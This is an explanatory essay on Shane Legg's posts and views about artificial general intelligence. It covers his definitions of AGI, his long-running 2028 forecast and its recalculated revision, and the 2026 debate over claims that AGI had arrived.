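# Shane Legg's X account and his public views on AGI, its timing and its safety

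## The account and the person behind it

Shane Legg is a New Zealand-born computer scientist who co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010 and is now Chief AGI Scientist at its successor, Google DeepMind. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI system with cognitive abilities as broad as a human's, though people disagree about how broad those abilities must be and how good the system must be at each task. Legg posts about AGI on X (formerly Twitter) as @ShaneLegg. Journalists and critics quote those posts, often without the interviews, papers and older blog essays in which he gives his reasons.

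### Career

Legg trained in mathematics and then worked as a software engineer, including at Webmind, a start-up founded by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. He first forecast human-level AI for the late 2020s while working as an engineer. According to a TIME profile from September 2023, he took the forecast seriously enough to go back to university. In 2003 he began a doctorate at the Dalle Molle Institute for Artificial Intelligence Research in Lugano, Switzerland. His supervisor, Marcus Hutter, had devised AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent that would do as well as possible across all computable environments, though nobody can run it. Legg's thesis, "Machine Super Intelligence" (2008), came out of that work and won him a $10,000 prize from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence.

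In 2009, as a postdoctoral researcher at University College London, Legg met Demis Hassabis. The next year they founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. Their stated aim was to build AGI and use it on humanity's problems. Google bought the company in 2014. Legg was its chief scientist from the start and took his present title in April 2023, when DeepMind merged with Google Brain, Google's other large AI laboratory. Since September 2026 he has also helped lead the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. Constantin (2026) reported its launch in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*.

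He is the least public of the three founders. TIME wrote that he "keeps a low profile", though colleagues had been hearing his opinions for years. In job interviews, he raised how soon AGI might arrive and what could go wrong, partly to see the reaction, since "a lot of people found that sort of thing completely bonkers". He also started an internal AGI discussion group, which had about 600 members by 2023, roughly a quarter of the staff.

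### Where the term came from

The name "artificial general intelligence" began as a suggestion for a book title. Around 2002 Goertzel and a colleague, Cassio Pennachin, were editing a collection on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. Their working title was "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. He recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for a better title, and Legg, who had worked for him earlier, suggested the phrase. Goertzel did not much like it, but he preferred it to the alternatives. The obvious rival was "strong AI", which the futurist Ray Kurzweil was using. That name implied that every existing program was "weak AI", which seemed needlessly insulting to the people who had built them. It also had an established meaning in philosophy, where John Searle had used it for the thesis that a system which behaves as if it has a mind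 really has one.

Legg gave his account of how the term AGI came about in Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast episode with the presenter Hannah Fry. AI systems at the time typically did one thing, such as playing poker or turning text into speech. Goertzel wanted to write about the older ambition of a machine that could learn, reason, use language, do mathematics and perhaps paint. Legg reasoned that if generality was the point, the name should include the word "general". He meant a field of study, but people online soon began asking when AGI would arrive, and the term came to mean a kind of machine, which, unlike a field, needs a definition. He told Fry that not defining it was perhaps a mistake. Much of the later quarrel over his posts stems from that omission. In September 2026, Musser's article *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is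 imminent* still described AGI as a technical term whose meaning had drifted.

Mark Gubrud, a researcher in Maryland, made the earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 paper on future technology and its dangers. Legg remembers it as a paper for a conference on nanotechnology and security. He and Goertzel learned of it only some years after their own exchange, so Legg arrived at the phrase independently. By Legg's account, Gubrud defined AGI by the cognitive work that people do in industry and similar settings, which is close to how Legg uses the term now. Goertzel claims the credit for spreading the phrase, though TIME divides that credit between him and Legg.

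### The account in figures

The news aggregator Digg keeps a profile of the account. On 14 October 2026 it showed 86.6K followers and 73 accounts that Legg follows, along with a bio that links to vetta.org, his old personal blog. Digg also sorts his posts by topic:

| Topic | Share of posts |
|---|---|
| AGI progress | 35.6% |
| Google DeepMind | 20.9% |
| Scientific applications | 18.4% |
| AI safety | 9.7% |
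| Post-AGI economics | 2.2% |

A machine sorted the posts, and Digg does not state the period covered, so the shares are only rough proportions. The labels also overlap. A post about a DeepMind paper on AGI safety could reasonably go under three of them, and a different classifier might move several points from one row to another. The large gaps would probably remain. The share for AGI progress is more than three times that for safety. The rows on the company and on science together make up about two fifths of the total, which is roughly what one would expect from a senior employee who passes on his employer's news.

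The shares measure how often he posts on a topic, which is a poor guide to how much he cares about it or how many people notice. Post-AGI economics is at the bottom of the table, but Elon Musk replied to one of his posts about it.

### What a post can show

That post announced a job opening. Telecomlive's *Google DeepMind co-founder and chief AGI scientist Shane Legg shares hiring post* quotes it at second hand. Legg wrote that "AGI is now on the horizon" and would deeply transform many things, including the economy. He was looking for a senior economist, reporting directly to him, to lead a small team on post-AGI economics, the study of how an economy might work once AGI exists. On 23 January 2026, Business Today's *Google DeepMind to study how economies function after AGI* (2026) reported an opening for a "Chief AGI Economist" in London and mentioned that the company had already advertised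 for a senior AI economist in November 2025. Legg's wording fits either round of hiring, so the post dates from sometime that winter.

An announcement like this is good evidence of what Legg is doing. He was prepared to spend a salary and his own time on the assumption that AGI is coming, which is stronger evidence of his belief than simply saying so. The announcement is much weaker evidence about timing, because "on the horizon" gives no date and comes from a job advertisement meant to make the work sound urgent.

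Somebody under the post evidently asked what "on the horizon" meant. Eseandre Mordi, in an undated article for the website Aigazine, reports that Legg answered with a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028, a forecast he had held for years. Unlike a prepared statement, a reply like this answers a question that a stranger chose. It shows what Legg believed on the day he wrote it, but seldom why he believed it. Mordi fairly complained that the exchange left "minimal AGI" without a clear definition, but Legg did define it elsewhere. On the podcast of 11 December 2025, he described it as an artificial agent that can at least do the kinds of cognitive things people typically can.

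When Legg posts a link to an interview or a paper, the evidence of his views is in the linked material, and the post adds little more than his name. In the same podcast, for example, he had 48 minutes with Fry and explained that current systems were still poor at learning new skills over a long period and at reasoning about what they see. He expected those gaps to close because he saw no fundamental obstacle, the measurements were improving, and his colleagues had ideas to try, such as a memory for new experiences that the system later trains back into the underlying model. He guessed that minimal AGI was about two years away, but said it might be one or five. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* took the 50% figure for 2028 from the same conversation. His reply on X gives the same figure, but not the range or the reasons.

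Some of his posts state an opinion without explanation, and readers can make too much of their exact wording. The psychologist Gary Marcus, a persistent critic of claims that AGI is near, reproduced one posted after Twitter was renamed in 2023. In it Legg defined AGI as "better than typical human performance" on nearly every mental task that ordinary people can manage, and added that he thought "we're not too far off". Marcus credited him with being clear but objected that this was a subtle redefinition, easier to satisfy than the one the two of them had discussed in public the year before. The wording also differs from the podcast, where the machine had only to do at least what typical people can do, not outperform them. Legg may have changed his mind, or he may have worded a short post loosely. The post alone isn't enough to tell which, and anyone who accuses Legg of making his definition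 easier to meet needs the longer texts from both years.

X also allows long articles, and the limits above mostly don't apply when Legg writes one. He can set out his premises and answer objections there, so readers should judge a long article as they would an essay.

X shows little to visitors who have not logged in, so many people read Legg's posts as reproduced by others. Marcus quotes the definition in Legg's own words, and Telecomlive quotes two sentences from the hiring post. Mordi mostly paraphrases the reply, so no argument should depend on the exact wording of that version. The number in it is reliable enough, since Legg gave the same one elsewhere.

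### The blog before the account

The link in Legg's bio leads to the Vetta Project, a personal blog he was writing before DeepMind existed, where he argued in public at greater length than he does now. Each year he reviewed his own predictions there. In the review for 2009, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he wrote that he had been exposed to far more neuroscience that year than ever before and that it had helped clarify his thinking about AI. He began his argument with computer power, using a graph from a talk he had just given at the Gatsby Unit, the neuroscience centre in London where he worked. The graph plotted the fastest computers of the previous 50 years by their scores on LINPACK, a standard test of how quickly a machine solves systems of linear equations.

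His most likely year for human-level AI was still about 2025, but the average of his estimates was now 2028. He also explained the change, saying he had become more systematic, not more pessimistic. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Fernhout, 2009), a message sent to a peer-to-peer research mailing list on 8 December 2009, includes the passage and its web address, so he can't have revised the prediction later.

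In another 2009 blog post, Legg disagreed with the Singularity Institute, whose prize he had won, about how to make AGI safe. As he understood it, the institute wanted a single, centrally coordinated effort to build a provably correct system. He thought that relying on one heavily constrained design was almost certain to fail, and proposed something like a venture-capital firm for AGI, which would back several promising teams and drop those that made no progress. Readers can dispute each step of an argument like that, which is hard to do with a post on X.

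The blog's second advantage as evidence is that in 2009 Legg had no company to speak for and no product to promote, so nobody can attribute his 2028 date to Google's interests. Those interests could have influenced his recent X posts, but only newer material can show whether he still holds the views he recorded as a postdoctoral researcher, before modern language models existed.

### Legg's views and DeepMind's

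Legg's posts are his own rather than company statements, but he is not a detached observer. Where his views differ from DeepMind's, they differ mainly in threshold and precision. *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of his September 2026 interview with the Financial Times, gives DeepMind's definition of AGI as a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human brain. In the same interview, Legg still forecast a 50% chance of *minimal* AGI by 2028, which is a lower bar. A headline saying that DeepMind expects AGI by 2028 would therefore misattribute Legg's forecast to the company and confuse minimal AGI with AGI as DeepMind defines it.

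The economist's job shows the same split between the company and Legg. In the passages that Business Today quoted, the company's job description refers to "the profound economic transformations that will accompany the arrival" of AGI and of artificial superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the human range. Those passages treat the arrival as settled but don't give a year, which Legg did in a reply to a stranger.

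His opinions may still affect what the company does. The economist was to report to him, and according to the job description the work would inform Google DeepMind's strategy.

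## What Legg means by AGI

Legg and Hutter's formula defines machine intelligence without reference to humans, but the definitions of AGI that people now quote from Legg all compare the machine with humans. The arguments over his posts are therefore mostly about which humans and which tasks he means.

### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists and looked for what they had in common. They settled on "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this mathematical, they took over the standard set-up of reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts and its environment responds with an observation and a numerical reward. Almost any game, puzzle or exam fits that pattern. An agent's universal intelligence is then:

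$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action.
- $\mu$ is one environment, a rule that gives the probabilities of the next observation and reward.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
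- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is the agent's score, the sum over all the environments.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ makes simple environments count for more. Each extra bit of description halves the weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justified this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 should expect 10 next, although a more complicated polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The formula also gives narrow systems low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would do very well in one environment with a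 tiny weight and badly in nearly all others, so a crude program that records which actions led to reward would outscore it.

Nobody can compute the score, because finding $K$ requires finding the shortest program that produces the required output. No general procedure can rule out every shorter program, since some may run forever and there is no general way to tell whether they will ever produce that output. Legg and Hutter accepted this and said they were offering a definition, not a practical test. They suggested estimating the score by generating random environments and trying the agent in each. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) addresses how to turn the definition into a usable test.

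The formula also does not specify a human level of intelligence. AIXI has the highest possible score, but Legg and Hutter did not know where a person would fall on the scale. They thought that the human brain, which is specialised for human senses, might not score very high compared with some learning algorithms. Scores also depend on the choice of "reference machine", the idealised computer used to measure program length. A different machine gives different lengths and therefore different weights, which can change the relative scores of two agents.

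*Universal Intelligence* has drawn criticism for its weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions across many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Legg himself was dissatisfied with the reference machine. In 2023 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*, that it was a free parameter and that the natural way to set it was to favour the kinds of environment people live in. Human intelligence is known to be possible and has changed the world, and a machine that matched it would matter economically and philosophically. These are reasons to care about the human level, but they don't show that it is mathematically special, and Legg did not claim that they did.

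### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) reviews nine existing definitions of AGI. Legg and his co-authors included one they attributed to Legg and Goertzel, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, but objected that it leaves open which tasks and which people. Their framework grades systems on performance, which is how well a system does a task compared with humans, and generality, which is the range of tasks on which it does that well.

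| Level | Performance required | Narrow example | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
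| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold | None |

The percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill. For English writing, that means adults who are literate and fluent in English, so outperforming people who can't read doesn't count. A general system reaches a level when it performs at that level on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. It doesn't have to perform physical tasks. It also doesn't have to be deployed, because legal or social obstacles could keep a capable system off the market.

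The chatbot ratings date from September 2023. Morris and colleagues judged the best language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics. Three years later, the mathematics example is badly out of date, but a system can still be at one level overall and several levels higher on particular tasks.

### Minimal AGI, full AGI and superintelligence

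Legg used a simpler scale in a December 2025 conversation with Hannah Fry. Minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that people typically can. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition. According to The Decoder, his examples of what full AGI adds are developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) goes well beyond the human range.

Legg's distinction between minimal and full AGI helps clarify a dispute that one of his posts started. In the 2023 post, which defined AGI by typical human performance, he added that some people now wanted to "set the AGI bar so high that most humans wouldn't pass it". Marcus thought Legg had lowered the bar, and pointed to five tasks that Marcus himself had earlier proposed as a test of AGI. Ordinary untrained people could do three of them but not the other two. On Legg's later scale, those three tasks belong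 to minimal AGI and the other two to full AGI. Morris and colleagues cite Legg's 2008 thesis for the "typical people" definition, which suggests that he held it well before the post, although Legg is a co-author of their paper, so the citation isn't independent evidence.

Marcus also thinks an AGI should be reliable at whatever someone asks it to do, an objection the two thresholds don't answer. People are bad at long multiplication, for example, and nobody would buy a calculator that was only better than the average person. A machine could reach minimal AGI while making mistakes as often as a typical person does, which would not be good enough for many jobs.

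Minimal AGI is a different standard from Competent AGI, the similar-sounding level at which Morris and colleagues placed Legg's older definition. Most people can't translate a contract from Portuguese into English, for example, so a system that fails at this can still be a minimal AGI. To be Competent at that task, a system has to match the median adult who can translate contracts. The two standards agree on tasks like following a story or recognising an object, because the typical person is about as good at them as the skilled adult.

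In another respect, Competent AGI is easier to reach than minimal AGI. It requires median performance on *most* tasks and tolerates some failures, whereas Legg told Patel he would want to be sure the system "didn't have a gap". A system could therefore be a Competent AGI but miss minimal AGI because it fails at a few everyday tasks. It could also reach minimal AGI without the specialist skills that Competent AGI requires. The difference in tolerance may be small in practice, because Morris and colleagues expected the required percentage of tasks to be very high, though probably not 100%. They declined to set an exact figure.

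### Measuring progress by faculty

Google DeepMind's latest attempt at measurement, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), changes the comparison group again. The paper, which has Legg as last author, divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing text, speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the eight.

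An evaluator would test each faculty with private tasks, so that the system could not have seen the answers in training. A large sample of people would then do the same tasks under the same conditions. The resulting profile would show the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. Burnell and colleagues propose a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. This sample is much closer to Legg's typical person than the 2023 comparison group of skilled adults was, though it leaves out the least educated people.

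Burnell and colleagues describe several profiles without calling any of them AGI. A system above the median in all ten faculties looks much like minimal AGI. But each faculty's score combines many tasks, so a system could beat the median person at reasoning overall and still fail at a kind of reasoning almost everyone finds easy. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten looks more like full AGI, but Burnell and colleagues warn that no practical sample will capture the full extent of human ability. The 99th percentile is also a level that one adult in a hundred reaches, and far fewer adults than that have devised an important scientific theory.

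The profiles are also still hypothetical. In March 2026 the group found large gaps in the available tests for metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Many of the good tests in other areas were public, so models might have trained on them.

### Legg's test

Legg described his test for AGI to Patel in 2023. The system must first match human performance on a comprehensive suite of cognitive tasks. People then try to find something that humans can clearly and typically do but the machine can't. If they can't find anything, he would say "we're probably there". By the Fry interview, he had made the search more demanding. According to The Decoder, teams would search for months, with full access to every detail of the system.

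Developers know, or can guess, what is on a benchmark. The hunt makes up for this weakness because searchers are free to invent tasks aimed at wherever the system seems weak. A single ordinary task that people can do and the system can't is enough to show that the system has not reached the threshold.

Such a search may never end, because nobody can list everything people can do and a sceptic can always ask for more time. Legg conceded to Patel that some undiscovered failure might exist, but said that if people couldn't find it with some effort, the machine was an AGI for all practical purposes. Morris and colleagues similarly expected that the remaining failures would eventually be too specialised or atypical to matter.

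I think a better reply is available in *Universal Intelligence*, where Legg and Hutter discuss random sequences.

No finite set of tests can prove that a sequence is random, because a deeper pattern might escape all of them. Statisticians use such tests anyway, and Legg and Hutter concluded that an imperfect test should be improved without changing the definition. On that view, a system is a minimal AGI if it has no ordinary gaps, and a long search that finds none is strong but fallible evidence that it qualifies. Everyone can then agree beforehand on a date to end the search.

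Somebody still has to set the date and choose the team, and The Decoder's account covers neither. The system also has to stay unchanged during testing. If the developer repairs each failure as the team reports it, the team is soon testing a different system, and the months of testing ought to start again.

### Exceptional skills before ordinary ones

The systems of late 2026 haven't gained abilities in the order Legg's scale sets out. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra credits the model with helping to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. Days later OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), a stronger internal model produced the proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. But according to Constantin, the DeepMind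 Institute's launch essay, which Legg signed as a director, stated that same month that current systems still fail at some basic tasks.

Legg reserves achievements such as proving a famous theorem for full AGI, so these systems have part of full AGI before they have completed minimal AGI. His definitions allow a system to acquire the exceptional skills first, but not to complete full AGI before minimal AGI, because full AGI includes ordinary human cognition too. In principle, a system could reach both thresholds on the same day, when it gained the last ordinary skill it lacked. Legg's guess that full AGI would follow some years after minimal AGI therefore depends on how many exceptional skills are still missing when minimal AGI is reached.

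This makes minimal AGI a poor warning signal for anything that depends on one exceptional skill. A theorem-proving machine affects mathematicians whether or not it can follow a film. Morris and colleagues warned in 2023 that a system with strong chemical engineering skills and weak ethical reasoning could be dangerous.

### The dispute of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, spoke of "the AGI era" and said of AGI, "For me personally, I do think we're there." But The Next Web (2026) noted that OpenAI's official account listed benchmark results and did not use the term. On 6 September Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived". TechSpot (2026) pointed out that this was his second such announcement of the year. He had based the first on the popularity of AI agents. Marcus replied within hours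 that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions".

Legg told the Financial Times that it was premature to say AGI had been achieved. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, so he had an obvious interest in saying this, just as Huang had an interest in selling chips. But Legg, unlike Huang, had already published the standard he was applying.

The AGI Society, which has its own conference and journal, noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had given a definition or a test. On 10 September it compared Astra with tests that researchers had proposed, stressing that none is generally accepted. For Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. Astra's benchmark results were uneven. It scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer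 use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench.

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depends heavily on the software around the model. The benchmark tests whether a system can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 62.7% with the standard software and 99.9% with software that preserves the model's reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues prefer to evaluate the whole system, including its tools, which favours the higher figure. They acknowledge that how intelligent a model is judged to be then depends on what surrounds it. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels, but ARC Prize cautions against treating a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

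Whether Brockman was right depends on the definition of AGI. OpenAI's charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, which Morris and colleagues match to level 4, Exceptional AGI. That is a hard standard for a model with Astra's mixed results on professional tasks, and Competent AGI is a more plausible fit. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* takes roughly that position and accuses critics such as Marcus of shifting the definition of AGI towards superintelligence.

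Whether an AI qualifies as minimal AGI depends on whether it still fails at ordinary tasks. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would "eat my hat" if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Legg's test would give people months to look for such failures, with full access to the system, but Astra had been out for three days when Huang made his announcement.

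## The 2028 forecast and its revision

Legg has used 2028 in his forecasts of human-level AI since 2009. On his blog, he gave the year as an average. In recent interviews, he has given a 50% chance of human-level AI by then, which he raised to 65% in November 2026. Someone who keeps giving the same odds for the same date is growing more confident as the date gets closer, so working out how far Legg has changed his mind takes some arithmetic.

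### The original numbers

A forecaster can reduce a spread of possible dates to one year in several ways. The mode is the most likely year. The median is the year by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. The mean is the average of the years, weighted by probability. If the spread has a long tail of late dates, the mode comes first, then the median, then the mean.

In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, Legg's forecast for human-level AI had a mode of about 2025 and a mean of 2028. The mean was later because of the probability he assigned to the years between 2030 and 2040. He was 90% confident that the date lay between 2018 and 2036, and he gave no median. He also predicted that when human-level AI arrived, sceptics would deny that it had.

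Readers soon stopped distinguishing between the two years. The blogger Al Fin (2009), in *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI*, reported that Legg expected human-level AI "around the year 2025 to 2028". This treats two summaries of one probability distribution as the ends of a three-year range, when Legg's 90% range covered eighteen years. Al Fin reported the wider range in the next sentence, but the headline included only 2025.

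That autumn, Legg had presented a scenario with an even earlier date. Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020’s*, describes a talk Legg gave to about 50 people at Birkbeck College, London, on 31 October. Its last slide offered "a vision of the early 2020's". The talk doesn't conflict with a mode of 2025, since a scenario can be worth discussing even if it isn't the most likely outcome.

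On 31 December 2011 Legg left the forecast unchanged. He now described it as a log-normal distribution with its mode in 2025 and its mean in 2028, assuming no nuclear war or similar catastrophe. In a log-normal distribution, the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so the wait can't be negative but can be very long.

The familiar "50% by 2028" comes from a written questionnaire that Legg answered earlier in 2011. He gave 2018, 2028 and 2050 as the years by which he saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of human-level machine intelligence, assuming no war or disaster intervened. These dates don't quite fit the blog's curve, which reaches 50% in late 2026 and 90% in 2036, so he probably didn't calculate one from the other.

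### Later versions

Legg became less precise about the date over the next decade. In February 2022, he told Hannah Fry that he had "always felt" the chance of AGI was about 50-50 "somewhere around 2030-ish", according to *DeepMind: The Podcast—Excerpts on AGI* (2022). He said that if AGI didn't come within a decade, it might take three. In October 2023, he told Patel that he again saw a 50% chance of AGI by 2028.

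In December 2025 Legg specified that his 50% chance of AGI by 2028 referred to minimal AGI. The Decoder reported that he expected full AGI three to six years after that. His best guess for minimal AGI was about two years away, which would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. When he spoke to the Financial Times in September 2026, he still gave a 50% chance of minimal AGI by 2028.

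Legg revised his forecast in replies on X on 25 November 2026. According to Digg, he put minimal AGI before 2028 at "over 50% likely" and then offered a provisional 65%. He gave no reason. "Before 2028" is also a stricter deadline than "by 2028", which many people would take to include 2028.

### How large the revision was

The 2011 forecast is precise enough to show what it implied for later years. Let $T$ be the wait in years from the start of 2012, with $\ln T$ following a bell curve of mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Then:

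$$\text{mode} = e^{\mu-\sigma^2}, \qquad \text{median} = e^{\mu}, \qquad \text{mean} = e^{\mu+\sigma^2/2}$$

Legg's mode of 2025 is 13 years after the start of 2012, and his mean of 2028 is 16 years after. For a log-normal distribution, dividing the mean by the mode gives $e^{1.5\sigma^2} = 16/13$, so $\sigma$ is about 0.37. The median is then 14.9 years after the start of 2012, in early December 2026, and the forecast implies a 57% chance of human-level AI before 2028.

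That 57% was the chance as seen from 2011. By 25 November 2026 the curve had used up 49.8% of its probability on dates that had passed without AGI. Another 7.6% lay between that day and the start of 2028. As a share of the 50.2% that remained, 7.6% is about 15%. The same calculation for his other statements gives this table:

| Date | Legg's statement | 2011 curve: before 2028 | 2011 curve: by the end of 2028 |
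|---|---|---|---|
| December 2011 | Mode 2025, mean 2028 | 57% | 64% |
| February 2022 | About 50% by "2030-ish" | 50% | 57% |
| October 2023 | 50% by 2028 | 42% | 51% |
| December 2025 | 50% by 2028, for minimal AGI | 26% | 37% |
| November 2026 | 65% before 2028, for minimal AGI | 15% | 28% |

If "by 2028" includes 2028, the 50% he gave Patel in 2023 was almost exactly what his old curve implied. His reputation for consistency was deserved up to then. Two years later he still gave 50%, but the curve's figure had dropped to 37%, or 26% if 2028 is excluded, so he had become considerably more optimistic. His November reply went further still, as going from 15% to 65% multiplies the odds by about ten.

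The result doesn't depend much on the choice of curve. A curve that starts in 2010 and uses the mode and mean from the 2009 post gives 14% instead of 15%. The questionnaire's dates give roughly 8% if the probability rises evenly between 2018 and 2028. It matters more whether "roughly human level" in 2011 meant the same thing as minimal AGI does now. If Legg had something harder in mind then, part of the apparent revision comes from a lower standard. The calculation also assumes that minimal AGI had not arrived by November 2026. Legg had told the Financial Times in September that claims that it had arrived were premature.

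What AI systems learned to do in those years may well justify a tenfold change in the odds. Legg's questionnaire answers from 2011 suggest one possible reason for the change. Asked for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years, he hesitated, then said "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding between them. GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 come fairly close to that, although the games are simple grids. It is only a guess that Legg had anything like this in mind in November.

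### The argument for the date

Legg told Patel that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, though his 2009 post implies a date nearer 1999. He took from the book the premises that computing power and the quantity of data would both grow exponentially for at least a few decades. He reasoned that algorithms able to exploit more of both would therefore become increasingly valuable, so people would look for them and probably find them. Better algorithms would make chips and data more valuable and attract more investment. He expected that some time in the 2020s developers would be able to train a model on far more data than a person experiences in a lifetime, and that this would eventually lead to AGI.

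The premise about computing has held up well. In 2009 Legg expected the fastest supercomputers to reach about $10^{18}$ calculations per second by 2020, and the first machine to reach that speed on the LINPACK test arrived in 2022. A reader objected that the brain runs on 30 watts, so something must be wrong with the hardware. Legg replied that a processor's energy use rises with the square of its clock speed, so a hundred cores running at a tenth of the speed would use the same energy as one fast core and do ten times the work, provided the work could be divided up. Graphics chips were already moving toward this design.

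He concluded from this that computing power was "unlikely to be the issue anymore" for whether AGI was possible. But in April 2026 his co-founder, Demis Hassabis, called computing power the biggest bottleneck, according to the Chinese news report *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026). Both can be right, since AGI may be possible long before anyone has enough chips to build it. A forecast of when AGI will arrive still has to account for the supply of chips.

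The premise about data is weaker, because the amount of data stored worldwide can grow exponentially without adding much new for a model to learn. Legg said on Google DeepMind's podcast that closing some gaps in models' abilities takes particular kinds of data, such as examples that require reasoning about a picture.

Valuable algorithms won't necessarily be discovered, because a strong incentive makes people search but doesn't make the thing easy to find. Cheap fusion power would be worth a fortune too, and nobody has achieved it. Legg's second reason for optimism in 2009 was neuroscience. He thought the brain looked like a sensible design for an AGI, and that researchers already understood a good deal of how it learns from reward. The cortex was the hard part, but he guessed that within ten years machine learning would produce something able to fill its role, and named deep belief networks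 and slow feature analysis among the candidates. Somebody did find a scalable algorithm, as he expected, and the language models built on it arguably fill much of that role. But it was the transformer, a 2017 design that neither he nor anyone else had proposed in 2009.

Legg's forecast includes the time to invent things that language models lacked. He told Patel that they had no memory for quickly learning specific facts, and that fixing this would take a change of architecture. He also thought they would need to search through possibilities to be truly creative. The need for these inventions is one reason his forecast was only 50%. It also means the forecast conflicts less than it seems to with a 2025 survey, cited by a reader under an essay in Helen Toner's newsletter, in which 76% of AI researchers did not believe current approaches would achieve AGI.

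The last step, from a lifetime's data to AGI, is the hardest to defend. Patel pointed out that models need trillions of words, far more than any person sees. Training on more data than a human gets could therefore be a sign of how inefficiently they learn. Legg answered that models learn instantly from what is in their context window and slowly during training, but lack something in between. He did not consider this a fundamental limitation.

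Training on more text than any human could read also doesn't give a model practice at messy tasks such as running a shop. Wiblin (2026), reviewing the evidence on AGI timelines, counts the gap between AI performance on clean and messy tasks among the four biggest unresolved questions in AGI forecasting. The best attempts to measure it include simulated vending machines, a "village" of AI agents that organises live events, and a real café and shop whose AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The gap matters for minimal AGI because minimal AGI covers what people can typically do, and much of that is messy.

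### The proto-AGI prediction

In the 2011 post, Legg also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years. It would have basic vision, hearing, movement and language, essentially all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones.

By the end of 2019 researchers had built learned systems for each of these abilities separately, but no one had combined them all in one system. DeepMind's Gato, which appeared in May 2022, was a single network that could chat, describe images, play video games and control a robot arm, but even it doesn't strictly qualify because it couldn't process sound.

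The prediction failed, but only by two or three years if Gato is close enough to what was predicted. A similar delay in the main forecast would move Legg's most likely year for AGI from 2025 to 2027 or 2028.

### Other forecasters

Legg's dates were early even among people who took AGI seriously. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) summarises a poll of 21 people at a 2009 conference on AGI. Their median dates for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI would pass a Turing test were 2020, 2040 and 2075. Legg's questionnaire answers, which were for human-level intelligence, were 2018, 2028 and 2050.

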